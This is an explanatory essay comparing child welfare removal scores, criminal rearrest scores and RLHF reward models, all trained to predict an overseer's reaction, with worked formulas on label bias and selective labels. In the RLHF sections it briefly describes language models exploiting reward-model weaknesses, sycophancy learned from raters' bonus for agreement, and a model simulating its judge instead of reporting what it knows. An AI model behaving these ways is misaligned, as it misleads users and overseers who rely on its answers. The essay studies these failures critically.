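# Training Models to Predict the Overseer's Reaction: Agency Involvement, Rearrest and Rater Approval

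## What the three kinds of model are trained to predict

A supervised learning model is a statistical model that a developer fits to past cases with known answers, called labels, so that it can estimate the answer in new cases. Sometimes the label is the fact of interest, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. In other fields nobody has a record of that fact, so developers use what somebody did about the case as the label. A child welfare agency wants to know which children will come to harm, but its records show which children a court took from their homes. A judge wants to know which defendants will commit a crime if released, but the records show whom the police arrested. A company wants its chatbot to give good answers, but its data show which answers people preferred.

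The *overseer* is the person or institution whose response supplies the label. The *recorded reaction* is that response as it appears in the data. The *underlying outcome* is what the overseer wants to know about or bring about. A model fitted to recorded reactions predicts those reactions, and whether it also predicts the underlying outcome depends on why the overseer reacted to some cases and not to others.

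| | Child welfare score | Criminal risk score | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying outcome | Harm to a child | A new crime | A good answer |
| Overseer | Child welfare agency and court | Police | Rater |
| Recorded reaction | Removal from home | Arrest | Preference for one of two answers |
| User of the prediction | Call screener | Judge | A training algorithm |

### Why developers settle for the reaction

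The police never hear about most crimes. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025), the US government's annual report on its survey of crime victims, estimates that the police heard about 48% of violent victimizations and 30% of property victimizations. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), agencies cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes, either by an arrest or by "exceptional means", such as the death of the suspect. Multiplying these figures suggests that the police clear roughly 23% of all violent crimes and 5% of all property crimes. This estimate is rough because the sources cover different years and the survey counts simple assaults, which the FBI's violent crime total leaves out. These rates are also per crime, so the chance of arrest is higher for a person who commits several. Someone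 who commits ten thefts, each with an independent 5% chance of arrest, has about a 40% chance of at least one arrest.

Researchers can ask people what they have done. Das and Butts (2026) note in *Recidivism* that self-reports cover more than the justice system will ever find out, but people may not answer accurately or honestly. Policymakers therefore rely mostly on official records, and each agency tracks its own actions. Police forces count rearrests, probation offices count revocations, and prisons count readmissions.

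Harm to children is at least as hard to observe. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, who developed the best-known child welfare score, write in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) that true maltreatment rates are "very difficult, if not impossible, to determine". The most serious injuries are usually discovered, but they are rare, and a model needs many examples of what it is trained to predict. Removals are much more common. The State of Oregon found that 13% of the abuse and neglect reports it had assigned for investigation led to a removal within two years, as did 8% of the reports it had not assigned.

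With chatbots, the obstacle is that ideal answers are expensive and slow to write, and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct response (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better.

### From referral to removal

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. The county's Department of Human Services describes the process (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). When the agency receives a referral, which is a report of suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener records the allegation, checks the names against county databases and runs the model, which returns a risk score from 1 to 20. The screener and a supervisor then decide whether to screen the referral in, meaning the agency will investigate, or screen it out. If the score is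 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the default is to investigate. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors regularly override both defaults. The investigator never sees the score. If the investigation finds a serious enough danger, a judge may order a removal, which places the child outside the home.

The second version of the tool, which narrowed the target to removal alone, uses that order as its label and estimates the chance of removal within two years of the referral. Vaithianathan and her co-authors started from 82,211 records of a child named in a referral between 2010 and 2014 and kept the 45,801 in which the agency had investigated. They fitted the model on about 70% of these and tested it on the rest. The inputs came from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth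 records. The score is a rank, so a 20 means that the child's predicted probability of removal is in the highest 5%. A referral takes the highest score of any child on it. Given one random case that ended in removal and one that did not, the model ranks the first higher about 76% of the time.

All of this accuracy is in predicting removal. But Allegheny County DHS's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". It does not mention that inferring harm from removal needs justification.

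### From booking to rearrest

Criminal risk scores inform decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In a bail decision, a judge decides whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail, and on what conditions. One tool for this is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), described in *How the PSA Works* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which helps courts use it. The PSA combines nine facts, including the defendant's age, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates. Each fact adds points according to how strongly it was associated with the outcome in past cases. The totals become two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear in court and one for a new arrest, and a flag for a new violent arrest.

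In Utah, a jail booking triggers the calculation, and the judge has the result within 24 hours of the arrest, according to the Utah Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions*. Judges typically also know the facts of the case, the strength of the evidence and the person's ties to the community, and APPR stresses that they always make the final decision. After that, the police decide whether to make an arrest, and any arrest during pretrial release counts as a "new criminal arrest", including one by citation or summons. Even a failure to appear is partly a reaction, because a missed hearing counts only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar.

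APPR correctly describes its prediction as the likelihood that people will "remain arrest-free". But the judge is concerned with public safety, and someone reading a score can easily mistake it for a prediction about public safety.

Both scores have the same gap in their training data. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, point out that courts can observe rearrest only for the defendants they release, and agencies can observe removal only for the reports they investigate. A child whose referral the agency screened out can enter the removal data only through a later report. Labels that exist only when an earlier decision made the outcome observable are called selective labels.

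### From comparison to reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models, the systems behind chatbots. Liu and his co-authors divide it into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on answers that people have written, so that it follows instructions. They then show raters a prompt with two or more answers from models, ask which is better, and fit a *reward model* to these comparisons. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the last stage, a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher numbers, without an official weighing each prediction against other evidence. A penalty discourages the language model from drifting too far from the first-stage model.

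In one example from PRISM, a public dataset, someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", which was out of date. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and suggested checking a recent source. The second answer was correct, but it was also longer, more courteous and more careful, and the label records only that the rater preferred it, not why.

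### What a model fitted to reactions estimates

Let *x* stand for everything the model has to go on in a given case. Let p(x) be the chance that the underlying outcome is present, s(x) the chance of a recorded reaction when it is present, and f(x) the chance of one when it is absent. A reaction can come about in only those two ways, so its total chance is

q(x) = s(x)p(x) + f(x)(1 − p(x)).

A flexible model with enough data learns q(x), and nothing in the training data moves it towards p(x). Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove the formula for labels whose error rates may differ from case to case. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, use a simpler version for crime, which assumes that nobody innocent is arrested, so f is zero. They grant that this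 assumption is implausible, and they call people who reoffend without being arrested "hidden recidivists".

Suppose that s and f are the same for everyone. The formula then rearranges to q(x) = f + (s − f)p(x), a straight line. The gap between any two cases is

q(x₁) − q(x₂) = (s − f)(p(x₁) − p(x₂)),

so as long as s exceeds f, the case with the higher p also has the higher q. Take s = 40% and f = 1%. A person with a 10% chance of offending has a 4.9% chance of arrest, and a person with a 50% chance of offending has a 20.5% chance. Both numbers are far too low as estimates of offending, but the order is right. For a tool that reports ranks, as Allegheny's does, the order is all that matters, and the top 5% by predicted removal would also be the top 5% by predicted harm. If s equals f, the reaction carries no information about the outcome, and if s is smaller than f the ranking comes out upside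 down.

Now let s vary. In group A, 30% of people offend and the police arrest 20% of the offenders. In group B, 20% offend and the police arrest 40% of the offenders. Nobody else is arrested. Out of a thousand people in each group:

| | Offenders | Share of offenders arrested | Arrests | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 20% | 60 | 6% |
| Group B | 200 | 40% | 80 | 8% |

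A model that can tell the groups apart gives B the higher score. This correctly predicts arrest but ranks the groups in the wrong order for offending. More data would only bring the model's estimates closer to the arrest rates of 6% for A and 8% for B. The order reverses because B's offenders are twice as likely to be arrested, while A's members are only one and a half times as likely to offend. If the police had arrested 25% of B's offenders, B's arrest rate would have been 5%, and the model would have ranked the groups correctly.

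Unwarranted reactions can easily do the same damage when the outcome is rare, because f then applies to nearly everyone. In an invented example, an agency is equally good at catching real harm in two kinds of family, with s = 50%. In the first kind, the chance of harm is 15% and the rate of unwarranted removal, f, is 2%. In the second, the chance of harm is only 5%, but the families are poorer and more closely watched, and f is 10%. The chance of removal is about 9% in the first kind and 12% in the second, so removal is more likely where harm is less likely, even though the agency detects harm equally well in both.

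Constant s and f guarantee a correct ranking, but the ranking can also be correct when they vary. For example, if f is zero and the worst cases are also the most visible, so that s rises with p, the order stays the same and the gaps between cases widen. Menon and colleagues prove a related result for errors that concentrate on borderline cases, under some further conditions. They also find that the correct order is not guaranteed without conditions of this sort. A defender of a reaction-trained score can therefore accept that the overseer makes mistakes, and only has to show that the missed cases and unwarranted reactions, taken together, do not reverse the true order.

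Arrest may be an unreliable proxy for offending. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) finds that even for violent crimes, where many researchers had considered the proxy safest, the likelihood of arrest varies with the characteristics of the offence, including the offender's race. Matching people on their arrest histories does not remove the problem, as *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) explains, because two people with the same number of arrests may have committed different numbers of crimes. A systematic difference between the recorded reaction and the underlying outcome is called *label bias*, a term that Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) apply to arrest data from unevenly policed neighbourhoods in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. Because of label bias, a score can be unbiased as a measure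 of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending, as *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues is the case for COMPAS, a commercial risk score.

### The same problem in a reward model

A reward model has to turn comparisons into scores, and the usual way is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, the chance that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is

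P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

If two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 50%. If the first leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. Developers choose the reward function that makes the raters' actual choices most probable. Adding five points to every answer to a prompt would change no prediction, so a reward has meaning only in comparison with the rewards for other answers to that prompt.

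Suppose that raters choose by this formula, but that what they respond to is the quality of the answer, g(x, y), plus a bonus *b* if the answer agrees with an opinion stated in the prompt. Let a(x, y) be 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it does not. The gap that drives their choices is

d = [g(x, y₁) − g(x, y₂)] + b[a(x, y₁) − a(x, y₂)].

The reward function that best fits a large number of such choices is therefore g + b·a, up to a constant for each prompt, so it includes the bonus as well as the quality. If an accurate answer is half a point better than a flattering one, but the flattering one gets a bonus of one point, raters choose the accurate answer only 38% of the time, compared with 62% without the bonus. The fitted reward then scores the flattering answer half a point higher. Agreement has the same effect here as policing had in the example of groups A and B.

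A developer can't isolate the bonus for agreement and subtract it using the comparisons alone. They show that agreeing answers win more often than other features would predict, but not whether raters like agreement for its own sake or the agreeing answers were better in some way that nobody measured. To separate the two, somebody has to judge quality by other means, such as checking the facts. Such a bonus is one way to produce *sycophancy*, in which a language model endorses what the user believes even when it is false.

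### Where the cases part

The formulas treat the reaction only as a sign of something else. This fits some of the three cases better than others, because overseers sometimes care about the reaction itself. Fogliato and colleagues accept that rearrest may matter in itself, but note that crime harms society whether or not an arrest follows. Removal is a grave event for a family, and an agency has reason to predict it, but an agency that reduced removals by overlooking harm would have failed at its job. Approval has the strongest claim to matter in itself, because a chatbot exists to serve its users and satisfying them is at least part of the purpose of a good answer.

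A prediction can also influence the reaction it forecasts. Allegheny's score helps determine whether the county investigates a family, and a court seldom removes a child without an investigation. The county limits this effect by not showing investigators the score. A high bail score can instead prevent the new arrest it predicts, if it leads a judge to detain the defendant. Raters do not see the reward model's scores, but if developers collect new comparisons later, the answers come from a language model already trained with those scores.

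Only RLHF includes a step meant to raise the predicted reaction. Its last stage trains the language model to score higher on the reward model, and Liu and his colleagues warn that the language model may end up exploiting weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. No algorithm adjusts families or defendants to raise their scores, and they would mostly prefer lower ones. An error that would only misplace a few cases in a risk ranking can therefore do more harm in RLHF, where training pushes the language model to exploit it.

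There are roughly four views on training a model to predict an overseer's reaction. Some people think the recorded reaction follows the underlying outcome closely enough to rank cases usefully. Their critics answer that the model learns to predict what agencies and police will do, and to whom. A third view, which makes most sense for AI systems, is that the overseer's approval is the right target in itself. Many statisticians consider the reaction a flawed measurement of a real quantity, and would keep the data and correct for the flaws.

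## The view that the recorded reaction is a good enough measure

The people who build child welfare scores know that removal and harm are different. In their report on the Allegheny tool, Vaithianathan and colleagues grant that there are "valid concerns" that it predicts the system's response and not the true risk to children. They defend the tool on the practical ground that Allegheny's call screening staff make more than 80 decisions a day, with or without a score, and a score with an imperfect label may still help them decide better. Developers have therefore put much of their effort into finding the best label among the reactions that agencies record.

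### How Allegheny County settled on removal

The first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used from August 2016 to November 2018, contained two models. One estimated the chance that a court would remove the child within two years if the agency investigated. The other estimated the chance of a re-referral, meaning a new report about the same child, within two years if the agency did not investigate. The screener saw only the highest score that either model gave any child on the referral. If an older child scored 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, and a younger one scored 7 and 11, the screener saw 15 and could not tell whether it was a score for removal or re-referral.

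Even then, the county trusted one model more than the other. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the county used only the removal score to flag "mandatory" investigations, which supervisors could override. It set the threshold to catch as many children as possible who were at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal abuse.

The second version dropped re-referral, and Vaithianathan and colleagues explain why. A high re-referral score could reflect a custody dispute or another situation in which people keep calling about the same issue. Referral is also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so a model of future referrals tends to over-represent Black children. Screening staff told the county that the cases with high re-referral scores seemed less suitable for investigation. When the developers compared both scores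 with hospital visits for injuries, the re-referral score seemed to add nothing to the removal score. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services confirmed in 2024 that later versions have also predicted removal alone.

The developers deserve credit for checking re-referral as a target against data that the agency had not produced, and for dropping it when it did badly. But that check showed only that removal was the better of the two targets.

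Developers elsewhere considered more candidates and reached the same answer. For a suburban county near Denver, Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019), in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, tried removal and re-referral, each within 12 months and within 24, and chose removal within 24. They openly call it a "proxy" for a broader set of bad outcomes, and they also checked the score against later severe incidents. Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2022), in *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, list six outcomes from their earlier work in California:

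- any new referral
- three or more new referrals
- a new referral that the investigator substantiated, meaning found to be true
- a new referral that the investigator either substantiated or found inconclusive
- the opening of a case
- removal

Community members and other stakeholders in Los Angeles preferred removal as the outcome to predict because it was somewhat "outside of system". Substantiation is largely up to the worker and the agency, whereas removal requires a court hearing with lawyers. The two-year window had to be short enough for the outcome to bear on the current referral and long enough for help to make a difference. Nearly two thirds of the removals in the Los Angeles test data came after a further referral, so there had often been time to intervene.

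### What a judge adds to the label

In its list of frequently asked questions, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services addresses the objection that the tool just predicts the child welfare system's own decisions. It says that it is hard to find outcomes that are "truly independent of the system and not too rare to be predicted". It considers removal "reasonably independent" of the agency because a judge makes the decision and the parents, children and county all have lawyers.

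The point about rarity is strong. In the data for the Douglas County tool, which cover much of the Denver area, only 957 of 221,519 records of a referred child (about 0.4%) preceded a severe, near-fatal or fatal incident in the follow-up period. Those records concern 432 children. In Los Angeles, by comparison, about 13% of investigated children were in foster care at some point within two years.

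The point about independence is weaker. A judge who hears from all sides can refuse an unjustified removal, which lowers *f*, the chance of a removal without harm. But courts rule on the cases agencies bring to them, so a judge can do little to raise *s*, the chance of a removal where there is harm, for a child whose family the agency never investigated. If the agency overlooks some kinds of family more than others, good lawyers in court will not correct the resulting bias in the data.

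The county's own account also suggests that independence from the agency isn't enough. The county hedged when it described removal as independent, but not when it described re-referral that way, because re-referral calls come from the community. It still dropped re-referral, which had less to do with serious abuse and neglect. A label has to be close to the outcome as well as independent of the agency, and here the two requirements conflicted.

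In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2026) make a more modest claim for removal, and I think it is about as defensible as such a claim can be. They ran a trial of a similar tool in another Colorado county. They explain that its developers chose foster care placement as the outcome to predict because, although it involves some discretion, it is "one of the more relatively firm indicators of severe concern" that agencies have.

 

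Another argument for using removal as the measure is that a judge's order reflects information that nobody had when the call came in. A call screener usually spends 30 to 60 minutes on a referral and has only the caller's account and the records. By the time a judge orders a removal, an investigator has normally visited the home and the lawyers have argued about what the investigator found. A screener who knows which referrals tend to end in removal therefore has a useful hint about what an investigation might find, even if judges and investigators are sometimes wrong.

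### Arrests for violent crime

Defenders of rearrest also point to the available records. A standard criminal history check returns a person's whole arrest record, and the national database applies one set of definitions of violent crime. Researchers can therefore follow tens of thousands of people across the country without finding or interviewing any of them.

Some arrests make better labels than others. In *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) studied a score that federal probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people, comparing more than 33,000 Black and White offenders matched on age, sex and offence. They treat "any arrest or revocation" as potentially the most biased label, partly because probation officers who know the score can influence revocations. They consider arrest for any offence a better label, and arrest for a violent offence "the most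 unbiased criterion available", because police have much less choice about whether to arrest someone for robbery or serious assault than for drug use or a public order offence.

They offer three pieces of evidence that arrest is a valid measure, particularly for violence. About 60% of robbery victims describe their attacker as Black, close to the share in arrest data. Surveys of self-reported offending show similar racial differences, especially for serious and violent crime. And when people's circumstances change in ways that alter their risk, their likelihood of rearrest changes too. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* disputes the claim, but notes that its defenders also cite several analyses of violent crimes known to the police, which found that Black offenders were less likely than White offenders to be arrested.

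The evidence from victims and surveys addresses the most common worry, that racial differences in arrests only reflect policing. But it compares whole racial groups. Each group's share of arrests can match its share of offending even if the police catch some kinds of offender within the group far more often than others. A score that ranks individuals would pick up those differences. The evidence about changing circumstances shows that arrests contain some information about behaviour, which few critics deny.

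The better label, arrest for violence, is also rarer. In Skeem and Lowenkamp's sample, 27% of people were arrested again, but only 7% were arrested for violence. The score still ranked people well on the rarer label. It placed a person who was later arrested for violence above one who was not 72% of the time among Black offenders and 75% of the time among White offenders.

### Rater preferences in early RLHF

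For language models, the case for the recorded reaction began with the weakness of the alternatives. Developers had usually trained summarisation models to imitate summaries written by people, and judged them with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. In 2020, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI considered both to be rough proxies for quality. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they instead collected about 65,000 human comparisons to train models to summarise Reddit posts.

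Raters preferred the summaries of a model trained on these comparisons to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from the new models writing longer summaries. After the team controlled for length, raters still preferred the largest new model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

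Stiennon and colleagues also trained their raters, because an earlier project had produced summaries that its raters liked but its researchers thought were fairly poor. They gave the raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their judgements. The raters ended up agreeing with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). RLHF has an advantage here, because neither a child welfare agency nor a police force can train its overseers like this to get cleaner data. The reward model also learned something about content. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97% of the time.

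Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to general instructions, with about 40 contractors as raters, to produce InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Raters who had contributed no training data had much the same preferences.

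Raters should like a model trained to please them, so its results on other qualities are more informative. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks that required using only the text provided, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It did not improve significantly on tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the method fits a model to the stated preferences of particular people, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than to human values in general. These are early results, and developers have since supplemented rater approval with other signals, such as automatic checks of code and mathematical answers and ratings by other AI models.

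### Better than the unaided decision

All three defences rely on a comparison. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services expects that people will eventually see flaws in its early models, but asks them to judge the models on "their improvement over previous practice". That practice was weak. Before the tool, Allegheny's screeners had no formal risk assessment. They investigated 48% of the referrals that the model would have rated lowest, and only 1% of those investigations led to a removal within two years. They also screened out one in four of the children whom the model would have flagged for investigation.

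The Douglas County figures are more striking, because the developers followed children whom the agency had screened out. The agency had screened out over 40% of the children with a score of 20, and 27% of these were referred again and removed within two years. It had investigated 46% of the children with a score of 1, and 0.3% of these were removed.

However, these figures use removal to count the screeners' mistakes. If removal is a poor measure of harm, it is also a poor measure of how badly the screeners performed. The same problem affects a comparison that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites between a model and California's existing checklist. About 75% of the children whom the model placed in its highest risk group later entered foster care, compared with 50% of a group of the same size chosen by the checklist.

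A score can improve on the unaided decision without ranking every case correctly. Imagine an agency that can investigate 400 of 1,000 referrals, each about one child. A hundred of the children are in danger, and the screeners' own choices would reach 50 of them. Because of the score, the screeners replace 100 of their choices with 100 others. If 8 of the children they drop and 15 of the children they add are in danger, the agency reaches 57. This holds even if the score ranks the other 800 referrals badly.

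Suppose instead that the added families are mostly poor and closely watched, and that only 5 of their children are in danger. The agency then reaches 47 children, which is worse than before, but removals may not reveal this. Suppose that half of the children in danger in each group are eventually removed, and that 2% of the other children in the dropped group and 10% in the added group are removed unnecessarily. The dropped group would have about 6 removals and the added group 12, so the score would appear to double the agency's success rate if success were judged by removals.

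The argument therefore depends on the cases where the score changes someone's decision. Among these, cases with a higher chance of the reaction must also have a higher chance of the outcome. This is less demanding than ranking everyone correctly, but it is harder to check because screeners would have turned away many of the cases that a score adds. Because of selective labels, Allegheny's developers have to assume that what predicts removal among investigated referrals also predicts danger among the rest.

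Acting on the cases that the score adds must also do some good. Grimon and Mills distinguish between a child's level of risk and the benefit of one more investigation, which may be small for a family that the agency already knows well. The Colorado tool did not use the current allegation, so workers had to consider it themselves. Their training included the example of a child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse, whom the agency must investigate whatever the score. The best evidence for the whole argument comes from Grimon and Mills's trial, in which access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, because that result does not depend on removals. It is evidence for the score together with the people using it, and weaker evidence for the score alone.

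Whether the recorded reaction is a good enough measure also depends on the decision it is used for. In Los Angeles, a score in the top tenth alerts a supervisor to an investigation that is already under way, so a mistake mainly wastes the supervisor's time. Lowenkamp advises against using the federal probation score for sentencing or release without further research, even though the label would be the same.

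A reward model's ranking also has to hold for answers that the language model learns to write only after the raters have made their comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues found that the ranking held under light training, but that under much heavier training the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

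## The view that the model learns the institution's behaviour

Critics of these scores want to know what a score measures before asking whether it improves on unaided decisions. One critic wrote in Youth Today, a news site about services for young people, that the Allegheny tool "doesn't actually predict child abuse". On this view, a model that predicts removals well has learned how the county and its courts treat families, so a high score describes the county at least as much as the child.

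### Poverty and visibility

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks made the best-known version of this case in *Automating Inequality* (2018), a book about the automation of public services. She began with the families rather than the developers. In Harvard Law School's *Algorithms and their unintended consequences for the poor*, she recalls that many families in Allegheny County felt the system "confused parenting while poor with poor parenting". The call screeners she met worried, conversely, that the tool would overlook real harm.

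The county's databases cover people who use public services. They record a parent's counselling if it comes through a county programme, but not if the parent pays a private therapist. In a public reply to the county, Eubanks (2018) argues that this gives poor and working-class families higher scores and therefore more scrutiny. She quotes Erin Dalton, who then ran the county's data office: "We definitely oversample the poor." Dalton also told her that the data could still help to protect children.

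The model has two problems, which need different remedies. The first is missing information. The model cannot distinguish a wealthy family in trouble from one that is doing well if neither has records, and this would be true even if the county knew exactly which children had come to harm. The second is the label. If families in regular contact with public agencies are more likely to have a child removed at the same level of danger, the model will learn that too. Adding records from private therapists would help with the first problem, but it could also make the model better at predicting unwarranted removals.

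By Eubanks's account, the county threw out 30% of the highest-risk cases as baseless, and she counts these as errors too. These dismissals are imperfect evidence of error because they are also agency decisions, so a critic who distrusts removals as a measure of harm has the same reason to distrust dismissals as a measure of safety.

### What "accuracy" means for a removal score

In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), Gerchick and colleagues at the American Civil Liberties Union and elsewhere audited the tool. The county gave them the weights of the version then in use and nearly the same data the developers had used to train it. They ask how anyone can judge the tool's "accuracy", or say when it makes "errors", if it "predicts future agency actions" and also influences those actions. They leave the question open and report the developers' own measures without endorsing them.

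Suppose a child scores 20 and no removal follows. The model may have overestimated the danger, the county may have missed real danger, or an investigation may have brought help that made removal unnecessary. All three count as false alarms in the data. If a removal does follow, the prediction counts as correct whether or not the child was in danger.

The audit also found that quite different models can predict removal about equally well. The full model ranked a child who was later removed above one who was not 73.9% of the time. Excluding juvenile probation records lowered this figure only to 73.7%, but reduced the share of families with such records who were labelled high risk by more than 10%. These records appeared in 27% of referrals involving Black households and 9% of other referrals. Accuracy at predicting removal gives the county almost no reason to prefer either model, so including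 the records is a policy choice.

The same is true of the decision to let one child's score determine the label for a whole household. Gerchick and colleagues imagine a report about a five-year-old who scores 5, with siblings aged 10 and 15 who score 10 and 18. The oldest child's score makes the whole household high risk. The scoring is designed so that about 15% of children score 18 or more, so if siblings' scores were independent, a household with three children would have a 1 − 0.85³ ≈ 39% chance of containing at least one such child. Siblings share much of their history, which lowers that figure, but taking the highest score still raises household scores.

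When the auditors scored children individually, similar shares of Black and non-Black families received each score, except at 1 and 20. The household rule classified 33% of Black households as high risk, compared with 20% of non-Black households. Differences in the number of children did not explain the gap.

The gap could reflect more danger to Black children, more unwarranted removals of them, or both. Removal data cannot distinguish these explanations, so the gap does not prove that the tool overstates the danger. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites some evidence for the critics' view from Michigan. Baron and colleagues found that calls there about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. But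 that study had to use a later investigation, which is also an agency reaction, as its sign of maltreatment.

### How removal becomes harm

Two of the three people who wrote that 2026 paper built the Allegheny tool, and they define its output precisely, as the risk of a court-ordered removal within two years if the county investigates. In a 2024 report, Allegheny County DHS described the output as the probability of "safety issues so significant that a judge will order" a removal. This description adds a reason for the judge's order, and the model never observes that reason. The county's public page mentions only harm, not the judge or the investigation.

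A similar shift occurs within the 2026 paper. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a referral as a missed case if the county screened it out and a child on it entered foster care within six months. They take the placement to imply that the child suffered severe maltreatment at home. In an endnote, they acknowledge that this assumes courts remove only real victims, and that removal decisions may be subject to error and bias. They reply that the tool probably did not change how often courts make mistakes, so a fall in missed cases after its introduction is still informative. This defence is reasonable, but it is weaker if the score brings in families who face a higher risk of unwarranted removal, because the overall error rate could then rise even if courts behave as before. They conclude that the tool appears to have caught severe maltreatment that screeners used to miss.

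The wording matters to a screener who has a vague allegation and a score of 20. If the score is the likelihood of harm, it is evidence about the child and a strong reason to investigate. A score for the likelihood of removal means that the household's records resemble those of households that have lost children to foster care, and the screener would want to know how much of the resemblance comes from the agency's own past attention to the family. Screeners can read many of the same records, so one who treats the score as separate evidence of danger may count the same history twice. The word "harm" also makes a top score sound more conclusive than it is, since courts remove fewer than half of the children who receive one, according to the ACLU audit.

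According to research the audit cites, some screeners already adjusted for this by sometimes disregarding a high score when they thought it mainly reflected a family's socioeconomic status. They had to guess, because the tool does not show them the values behind a score.

### Arrests as a record of policing

Opponents of bail scores need only claim that policing differs enough between groups to reverse their order, as in the example of groups A and B. They often go further and argue that arrest data predict what the police will do, not what the defendant will do. Taken literally, that argument is too strong, because it would require the police to arrest innocent people as readily as offenders.

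In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the law professor Sandra Mayson defends a version of this weaker claim. She calls arrest "a poor proxy" for crime. In 2017, the arrest rate for Black Americans was at least twice the rate for White Americans in every category of crime except three related to alcohol, and about seven times as high for murder and robbery. Mayson distinguishes two possible causes. Police may arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, as they have for marijuana, which Black and White people use at similar rates. Or rates of offending may differ, because segregation and poverty affect who commits some kinds of crime. She takes no position on whether Skeem and Lowenkamp are right that the difference in violent arrests reflects different rates of offending.

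Unlike many critics, Mayson argues against rejecting algorithms. She compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. A judge who relies on intuition is also predicting from an unequal past, so rejecting them would "discard the precise mirror for the cloudy one". She would have courts decide which risk matters, probably serious crime, and predict it only if the data represent it fairly. Officials should then respond with support instead of restraint wherever possible. If the data don't represent it fairly, neither an algorithm nor a judge has a sound basis for using the prediction to justify coercion.

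### Raters who may have no preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a stronger version of this argument about reward models. An agency that removes a child is at least reacting to something about the family, whereas a rater who has to choose between two answers may have no preference. The paper draws on decades of survey research in which people gave answers to be cooperative, or to avoid seeming ignorant, and gave different ones when asked again months later. Other people form a view only when asked, from whatever the wording brings to mind. Raters may also interpret an instruction such as "choose the more helpful answer" differently, with one looking for information and another for emotional support.

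If raters choose at random, a reward model learns that the two answers are about equally good, which wastes data but does not favour either answer. If raters respond to the order of the answers or the phrasing of the question, the model can learn those habits as if they were values. It has then learned about the rating task, much as a removal model may learn about the agency. A related argument is that a more capable model may learn to simulate its human judge instead of reporting the information it has.

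Ghafouri and colleagues find frequent inconsistencies in two public datasets of ratings, but they accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They expect the most trouble with value-laden questions, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral. They want developers to test ratings for consistency before training on them, but do not think developers need to abandon RLHF.

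### Choosing another target, or none

If the model has learned the institution's behaviour, one remedy is to train it on a better target. Mayson recommends this where such a target exists, and rejects ease of measurement as a reason to predict "any arrest". Allegheny County did something similar when it dropped re-referral as a target, but severe injuries are rare, which limits how far this approach can go.

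A more radical conclusion is that officials should not base decisions about individuals on such predictions. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) come close to this in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages, they chose eight influential systems to examine, including COMPAS and the Allegheny tool. They consider any such system illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids seven common flaws.

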